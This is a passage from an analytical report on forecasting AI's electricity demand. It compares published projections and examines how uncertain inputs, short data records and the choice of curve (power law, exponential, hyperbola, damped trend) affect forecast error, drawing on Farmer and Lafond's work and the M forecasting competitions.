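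Schneider Electric's scenarios for the United States are far lower. Paccou and Wijnhoven project 16.4 GW of AI demand in 2030 if poor planning and power shortages hold the industry back, 33.8 GW if growth and efficiency stay in balance, and 65.3 GW if companies build without restraint, Utility Dive reports. In a fourth scenario, AI strains the power system so badly that demand later contracts. They call RAND's highest projection "extreme" and argue that some forecasts give too much weight to technology and too little to social and economic factors. (They quote 347 GW for it, slightly more than RAND's own figure.)

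Much of the difference arises because RAND's figure covers the whole world. Two later estimates help compare it with Schneider Electric's. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, listed 9,946 data centres, identified those oriented towards AI, and added their documented expansion plans. On that basis, the United States has 73% of AI capacity in 2030. The same share of RAND's 327 GW would be about 240 GW, still nearly four times Schneider Electric's highest scenario. The other estimate, in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, comes from Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

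| Source | Coverage | AI power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | World | 327 GW |
| Spencer and Singh (IEA central case) | World | 465 TWh, or 53 GW on average |
| Xie and colleagues | World | 48.5 GW of capacity, using 250 TWh |
| Modern Power Systems (EPRI and Epoch AI) | United States | Could exceed 50 GW |
| Xie and colleagues | United States | 35.3 GW of capacity, using 177 TWh |
| Utility Dive (Schneider Electric) | United States | 16.4, 33.8 or 65.3 GW |

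Capacity is higher than average use because data centres fill up gradually and rarely run at full power. Even so, RAND's figure of 327 GW is far higher than the others. If that much capacity ran constantly, it would use about 2,900 TWh a year, three times what the IEA projects for all data centres.

RAND's forecast has been close so far. Epoch AI's count of the chips sold by the end of 2025 implies about 20 GW, including the equipment and buildings around them, against RAND's 21 GW. If memory makers supply enough for 25 GW of servers a year in 2026 and 2027, which is the most they can, the total will reach about 70 GW, close to RAND's projection of 68 GW. Many of the chips may still be waiting for power, though. To get from 68 GW in 2027 to 327 GW in 2030, companies would have to add 86 GW a year, more than triple the present limit. The 2027 forecast is still plausible, but the 2030 one looks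 much too high unless memory production expands very quickly.

Schneider Electric's middle scenario is close to the 35.3 GW in documented US plans, and its highest allows for the 50 GW or more that EPRI and Epoch AI consider possible. Its lowest, 16.4 GW, now looks doubtful. If two thirds of the 20 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 went to the United States, the share in Xie and colleagues' figures for 2024, the country already had about 13 GW and needs only about 3 GW more to pass that level. Xie and colleagues' estimate for 2030 may also be too low, because a count of documented plans leaves out projects that companies haven't announced yet.

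Researchers disagree even about the recent past. Xie and colleagues estimate that AI-oriented data centres used 57 TWh in 2024, while the IEA's figures imply about 100 TWh. Their 2030 totals, 250 and 465 TWh, differ mostly because of these starting points, since they imply similar growth from 2024, about 4.4-fold and 4.7-fold. For the United States, EPRI and Epoch AI put AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025, while Xie and colleagues count 9.2 GW in 2024. Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, because many data centres do both AI and other work. Few operators publish what their sites do, and Xie and colleagues found direct evidence of AI use at only 181 facilities.

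### Uncertain inputs

A model built from causes needs a value for each cause, and many of those values are themselves extrapolations. The energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years after that, according to Koomey and colleagues. A careful model built in 2000 using the earlier rate would have underestimated the energy per computation in 2010 by a factor of about five.

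Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, show how far assumptions can spread a forecast. They fitted a power law to 26 models, relating the energy used in training to the number of parameters:

training energy = 0.000147 × parameters^0.878

The fit estimates energy in kilowatt-hours, and its typical error on models left out of the fit was a factor of about two. The four scenarios for AI's energy use in 2030 add assumptions about how fast models grow, how fast hardware improves, and how many large models companies train each year. They run from 7 TWh to 1,436 TWh, a 205-fold range.

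Most of that range comes from the scenario assumptions. Parameters double every year in the highest scenario and grow 20% a year in the lowest, which accounts for a factor of about nine over five years. Hardware cuts energy use by 10% a year in the highest scenario and 35% in the lowest, which adds a factor of five over the same period. Companies train 20 large models a year in the highest scenario and five in the lowest, a factor of four. Together, these differences multiply to about 190.

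In every scenario, Chen and colleagues also assume that answering queries takes 50 times as much energy as training, and they multiply the total by ten to include energy used outside data centres. Varying only these two numbers changes their second-highest scenario from 134 TWh to anything between 28 and 530 TWh. The multiplier of ten also hides how low the scenarios are for data centres alone. Without it, the highest comes to only 144 TWh in 2030, about what AI-focused data centres already used in 2025 by the IEA's figures.

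More detailed economics doesn't solve this. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to a large model of the economy, energy and climate. The model calculates AI's electricity use by multiplying demand for computation, which depends on national income and price, by energy per operation. If energy per operation stays constant, the model projects that AI will use about 420 TWh in the United States in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. The price response changes the result by at most 5%. But if demand responds more strongly to income (an elasticity of 3.5 instead of 2.5), electricity use in 2050 can be about 150% higher.

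With energy per operation held constant, a doubling of electricity use between 2030 and 2050 means that computation also only doubles. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured in chip sales, computation would double in about nine months. This slow growth in the model probably explains why electricity demand fell to levels Kim and colleagues call implausibly low when they let data centre performance double every 2.34 years until 2035, which is close to the recent rate for AI chips. They had also doubled their initial estimate of energy per operation to match observed electricity use. These steps are reasonable in an exploratory model, but its results for 2050 depend on an income elasticity borrowed from other services.

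The causes may also affect one another. Spencer and Singh write that cheaper and more capable AI leads people to use more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Koomey and colleagues reply that energy is only one of the costs of computing, so better energy efficiency doesn't generally increase total use. Both can be right, because Spencer and Singh are writing about cheaper AI in general, not only savings on energy.

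Suppose a 1% fall in price raises use by 0.7%, the middle value in Kim and colleagues' model. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, a chip that needs half the energy lowers the price by 5% and raises use by less than 4%. Better software that halves the computation per task can halve the whole price. Use then rises by 62%, but total computation still falls by 19%. If use instead rises by 1.2% for each 1% fall in price, the same software raises total computation by 15%. Nobody knows the true value for AI, and it may change as new uses appear.

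A single new source of data can also change a forecast's inputs substantially. In 2026 an engineer modelled the electricity that AI would need to do a given share of human work. His most important input was the number of tokens an AI system uses to do eight hours of a person's work. He first assumed about 140 million tokens, at $5 per million. After a reader pointed him to SemiAnalysis's data on agents doing analysts' work, he changed these inputs to about 10 million tokens and $1 per million. Because he estimated electricity from spending on tokens, the two changes reduce the estimated energy per workday about 70-fold if the other inputs stay the same. He kept a wide range around the new values because harder work may take many more tokens.

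### Query growth as a scenario

Tokens per workday is a form of query complexity, so the most important input in this causal model was the same quantity that forecasters had tried to extrapolate from a curve. Other models include query complexity implicitly. For Chen and colleagues, it is part of the ratio of the energy used for answering queries to the energy used for training, which they put at 50. If the number of queries grows as fast as the computation used for training, that ratio rises in proportion to computation per query.

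The three curves through OpenRouter's token counts give growth of 2.4-fold, 4.1-fold and 12-fold over five years. If the ratio of 50 is right today and computation per token stays constant, the 134 TWh scenario grows to about 320, 540 or 1,600 TWh, depending on the curve. Although the model separates parameters, hardware and training frequency, the choice between a power law and an exponential still changes its result fivefold.

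The assumption is harder to see in a model based on server shipments. The IEA's central case implies that AI computation will grow 12- to 17-fold between 2025 and 2030. The table shows how much computation this allows per query if the share used to answer queries stays the same.

| Growth in the number of queries per year | Growth over five years | Computation per query in 2030, compared with 2025 |
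|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4-fold | 8 to 12 times |
| 50% | 7.6-fold | 1.5 to 2.2 times |
| 100% | 32-fold | 0.4 to 0.5 times |

The exponential fit to OpenRouter's data, with its 12-fold growth, is compatible with the IEA's projection only in the top row, where the number of queries barely grows. Such slow growth seems unlikely, since the large AI providers reported a threefold increase in active users over the past year. Spencer and Singh also expect agents, which use far more tokens, to spread. For this growth to fit within the IEA's total, the computation per token would have to fall quickly. Spencer and Singh cite research finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, so such a fall is possible, but it would have to continue for years.

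A forecaster can make the assumption explicit by running the model with several growth rates for computation per query and checking each result against the supply of chips and memory. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly recommends that power companies prepare for a range of possible futures instead of choosing the most likely one. The supply check can rule out combinations that need more chips than factories can make, but it can't show which of the remaining combinations is right, because every row of the table leads to the same electricity use. Even if data centres use exactly 950 TWh in 2030, that total alone won't show whether the average query grew or shrank.

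## How far ahead a short record can be extended

Forecasters of every view use the same public record of tokens per request, which contains two yearly changes. A forecast for 2030 or 2040 covers a much longer period than that record does. Its reliability depends on both the record's length and how steady the growth is. A few values are enough to predict a quantity that grows by nearly the same percentage every year, but even a long record gives poor forecasts if growth varies widely from year to year. Researchers have measured how much each factor matters for technology costs.

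### The error of an extended trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and described each one as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K, the yearly volatility. Without shocks, the cost follows an exponential curve.

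In a random walk, a shock is permanent and later years build on it, whereas an ordinary regression on time treats an unusual year as a temporary departure from the line. The spread of reasoning models was a lasting shock to query complexity, but a mistake in one published token count is temporary.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the last value and add the average past change τ times. Future shocks contribute a variance of K²τ to the forecast error. The estimate of μ is also uncertain. If it comes from m yearly changes, its variance is K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies any error in μ by τ, this adds K²τ²/m. The total is:

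variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about past growth contributes more to the error than all future shocks combined.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with backtests. At each past date, they used only the latest six yearly values (m = 5) to forecast every later year for which they had data, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility to pool the results. The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts.

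They attributed the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year. In the corrected model, a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the next year's change. The variance becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where:

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula. Farmer and Lafond chose a value of 0.63 to fit the observed errors, and it matched them well at nearly all lead times. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gives only 0.25. Still, matching the errors at 20 lead times with a single adjustable number is good evidence that the formula has the right shape.

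The backtests may make forecasting look somewhat easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose cost had clearly fallen over the whole record, but a forecaster at the time would have had only the early part of that record. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose.

### Five years ahead from three changes

Suppose K is 0.5, so that in a typical year the quantity ends up about 1.65 times above or below its trend (e^0.5 = 1.65). Nobody can estimate K for query complexity from two yearly changes, but other technologies give some guidance. K is 0.15 for solar panels, 0.38 for computer memory and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster are more volatile, and a line through Farmer and Lafond's data gives:

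K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

OpenRouter's combined average token count for prompts and replies grew at about 0.5 a year, which corresponds to a K of 0.4. The invented series that rose tenfold in three years grew at 0.77 a year, which corresponds to a K of 0.6. Both K values rest on the assumption that rising token counts behave like falling costs.

With three yearly changes and a lead time of five years, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/3, or 13.3. Its square root is 3.65, and multiplying that by K gives a standard error of 1.83 in natural logarithms. If K is known, a 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the forecast. Since e^(1.96 × 1.83) is about 36, the band runs from about 1/36 of the forecast to 36 times the forecast.

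The band is far wider if the forecaster has to estimate K from the same three changes, because those changes may look steady by chance. The multiplier then comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, and rises from 1.96 to 4.30. The band widens to a factor of about 2,600.

| Yearly changes observed (m) | Standard error (logs) | 95% band, K known | 95% band, K estimated from the same changes | 95% band, K known, θ = 0.63 |
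|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.83 | 36 times | 2,600 times | 84 times |
| 5 | 1.58 | 22 times | 81 times | 52 times |
| 15 | 1.29 | 13 times | 16 times | 27 times |
| Unlimited | 1.12 | 9 times | 9 times | 18 times |

Increasing the record from three changes to fifteen narrows the band from a factor of 36 to a factor of 13, but no record can bring it below 9. At this volatility, the band passes tenfold after 2.8 years with three changes, 4.3 years with fifteen and 5.5 years with an unlimited record. If K were 0.15, as for solar panels, three changes would keep the band within tenfold for about 12 years. Volatility therefore limits the lead time more than the length of the record does. With K at 0.5, the band for a forecast 34 years ahead from four yearly changes is a factor of about 45 million.

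Three years of weekly averages give 156 changes, but if the shocks are independent, the formula still gives a standard error of 1.83. The extra values determine K much better, which shrinks the band from a factor of 2,600 to about 37, but only more years of data can improve the estimate of the growth rate.

Measurement errors in the last value distort the forecast especially strongly, because that value affects both the starting level and the estimated growth. If the last value is double the true one, a five-year forecast based on three annual changes will be 2^(1 + 5/3), or 6.3, times too high.

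### What the formula leaves out

These bands assume that the underlying growth rate never changes, so they leave out the error from choosing the wrong curve. In the invented series, the yearly changes in logarithms are 1.10, 0.69 and 0.51. Under the random walk, that decline is scatter around a constant 0.77, whereas under a power law it is the trend. Over the next five years, the exponential grows 46-fold, while the power law that starts one year before the first point grows 3.8-fold. If the power law is right, the exponential forecast will be twelve times too high even without further shocks.

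With K known to be 0.5, the band around the exponential forecast runs from 1.3-fold to about 1,700-fold growth. It includes all four power laws compared earlier, though not the hyperbola. But it is centred on 46-fold growth, so a planner who accepted it would consider 3.8-fold growth unlikely.

Farmer and Lafond didn't test power laws in time, so their results can't show which curve to use. More than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast, though few of their records are long enough to check. They also suspect that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. Query complexity measures how much people use, so it may behave more like production.

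Solar energy shows the risk of extending a production trend. Its production had grown 42.5% a year for three decades, and one forecast extended that rate to project that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The forecasters gave no error band because they had no tested method for predicting production. In late 2026, solar's share is still far below 20%.

### What the forecasting competitions found

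The best evidence on whether trends last comes from the M competitions, named after the statistician Spyros Makridakis. Forecasters extend many time series, and the organisers score the forecasts against later values that the forecasters haven't used. The first competition, published in 1982, had 1,001 series, mostly sales and economic statistics. Methods that extended a straight line usually overshot on long-range forecasts.

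Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a remedy called the damped trend. It estimates the current level and the current trend, then reduces the trend at each step by a factor φ, usually between 0 and 1:

forecast h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

If the damping parameter φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.9, each step adds 10% less than the one before, and the forecast levels off. On the 1,001 series, damping reduced the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%. The error fell slightly one step ahead, from 8.7% to 8.3%, and more at 18 steps, from 24.8% to 21.7%.

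A φ above 1 gives an exponential trend, which Gardner and McKenzie call "probably a dangerous option" in an automatic system. Most curves proposed for AI are steeper than the straight lines that overshot in the competition.

Cautious methods also did well in later competitions. In *Why the damped trend works* (2011), Gardner and McKenzie estimated φ from the data for the 3,003 series in M3, the third competition. They found that the fit damped the trend in 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. For yearly series the shares were 71% and 57%. Gardner notes in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015) that one method, Theta, beat the damped trend in M3. But Theta is also cautious, because it is equivalent to extending a trend half as steep as a straight line fitted to the data.

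Damping also works for exponential growth if the forecaster applies it to logarithms. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a quantity grows 12-fold in five years without damping, 6.3-fold if φ is 0.9 and 3.8-fold if φ is 0.8. With φ at 0.8, total growth can never exceed 7.4-fold. The power law with an exponent of 2 and the same current growth rate grows 5.1-fold over five years but never levels off.

The competition series only partly resemble AI data. Most are monthly or quarterly, and their typical errors are well under 50%, whereas two published figures for the same AI quantity can differ by a factor of two. The yearly series with strong trends are the closest match. In a subset of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie's method damped the trend in only about 20% of the 20 yearly series, and it was about as accurate on those 20 as a straight line. Forecasts from a rival system that damped every trend fell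 well below the data when the trend was strong. The competitions therefore give good reason to distrust noisy or erratic trends, but much weaker reason to expect a strong yearly trend to fade.

When a forecast covers a longer period than the record, the forecasting researchers Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend either damping the trend to zero or averaging it with trends in similar series. Gardner, who normally favours caution, thinks this goes too far. He regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.

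The record of training compute supports his objection, since a forecast that compute would stay at GPT-3's level would have been more than a thousand times too low five years later. Averaging with similar series is more promising, but the result depends on which series count as similar. Training compute, the computation used by popular image-recognition systems and the price of memory chips would each give a different growth rate.

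The competitions offer less support for curves that accelerate. Gardner cites Stephen Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies and products and found that those based on accelerating growth had the largest errors. That is a reason to require more evidence for a hyperbola than for a power law, although promoters' enthusiasm may also have contributed to the errors in forecasts of new products.

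### What would tell the curves apart

The six curves all rise tenfold over a three-year record, but a few more years of data would separate them. The table shows how much each one grows after the last data point.

| Curve | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, t0 0.5 years before the first point | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Power law, t0 1 year before | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
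| Power law, t0 3 years before | 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Power law, t0 10 years before | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Exponential | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Hyperbola that diverges 7 years after the last point | 2.7-fold | 8.8-fold | 37-fold |

With perfect measurements and no shocks, one year would be enough to tell the curves in the table apart. If each measurement has an error of about 20%, the growth between two of them is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Measured growth of 1.9-fold after one year would then fit every curve in the table. Measured growth of 3.5-fold after two years would rule out the hyperbola and the slowest power law, but not the exponential.

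Real shocks delay the answer further. With K at 0.5, they can move two years' growth by a factor of four in either direction, while the second power law and the exponential differ by a factor of only 2.4. The gap between the curves doesn't exceed the effect of shocks until the fifth year, so a forecaster would have to wait as long as the five-year forecast covers. By then the curves differ by a factor of 12, and shocks can move growth by a factor of 9.

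Better measurement can't remove these shocks, but averaging data from several providers might reduce them. A shock specific to one company, such as OpenRouter's shift towards programming, would partly cancel out. Separate records for each kind of query would also help by showing whether the average is rising because tasks are getting longer or only because the mix of queries is changing.

### Testing and reporting a forecast

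Tsai and colleagues note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best, so a forecaster can't justify a curve just by naming a standard technique. A backtest is more persuasive, but a short record allows very few test forecasts. If a series has T yearly values and each fit uses m year-to-year changes, the backtest yields (T − m − 1)(T − m)/2 forecasts with known outcomes. Four values with two changes per fit yield one forecast, one year ahead.

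In the invented series, a power law that starts one year before the record and passes through the first and third values predicts 9.6 for the fourth, while an exponential through the same two values predicts 14.7. The fourth value is 10, which favours the power law, but a single 30% measurement error could reverse the result, since a value of 13 would have favoured the exponential. A test one year ahead also provides little evidence about a forecast five years ahead. The practical alternative is to backtest the method on many related series with longer records, at the same lead time as the forecast, as Farmer and Lafond did.

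One backtest can't select a curve, so it is better to publish forecasts from several. Averaging them is also well supported. In M4, a competition with 100,000 series, the top entries combined several methods. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, explain that combinations help most when the methods make different errors. Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, came third by choosing a set of methods for each type of series and weighting them separately for each series. Newer models haven't changed this finding. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3, a model trained in advance on other series, on M4's monthly data. It matched good methods from 2018 but not the best. A combination of three classical methods had 13% less error than a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast and wasn't reliably worse than the leaders.

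Averaging works less well for the six curves. They are all fitted to the same four values, so an error in the last value pushes every forecast in the same direction. The result also depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of the six five-year forecasts is over 500-fold growth, nearly all of it from the hyperbola. The geometric mean is about 25-fold, or 9-fold without the hyperbola. Anyone who publishes an average should therefore list the curves behind it and their weights. Adding a forecast based on chip supply would probably improve the average more than adding a seventh curve, because its errors have different causes.

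For a power law, the forecaster should also publish a profile of the starting date, t0, listing the best exponent, the quality of the fit and the forecast for each possible date. The profile should state the measurement error, which determines which dates are acceptable. A common test adds up the squared gaps between the logarithms of the data and the curve, divides by the error variance, and rejects any curve whose total exceeds the best one by more than 3.84. If the values in the invented series have errors of 20%, the exponential's total exceeds the best by 2.2 and the hyperbola's by 3.7, so the test rejects neither, and forecasts from 2.9-fold to 3,300-fold growth all remain possible.

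If the errors are only 10%, the test rejects the exponential, the hyperbola and the power law that starts ten years before the record. The other three power laws give 2.9- to 7.5-fold growth. Halving the measurement error can therefore greatly narrow the forecast, but only if the scatter comes from measurement and not from lasting shocks.

Finally, a forecaster can state in advance which observation would count against the curve. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that planners tie any reassessment to concrete, observable indicators. Without such a rule, a forecaster can easily refit the curve each year with a new t0 and never admit that it failed.

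The OpenRouter data allow a test of this kind. The average for prompts and replies combined was about 5,400 tokens in late 2025, and the three curves fitted earlier give these values for the next two years:

| Curve | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from late 2022 | 7,000 tokens | 8,600 tokens |
| Power law from mid-2020 | 7,800 tokens | 10,600 tokens |
| Exponential | 8,900 tokens | 14,600 tokens |

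The value for late 2026 probably won't show which curve is right, because the highest and lowest predictions differ by only 27%, and the study's own figures for late 2025 already disagree by 19%. By late 2027 the gap between predictions is 70%. Forecasters could commit now to rejecting the power law from late 2022 if the average at that date is above 12,000 tokens, and the exponential if it is below 10,000. They would also need to specify now how to count cached text and agent calls, because a change in how either is counted could move the average past a threshold even if what people ask for stays the same.
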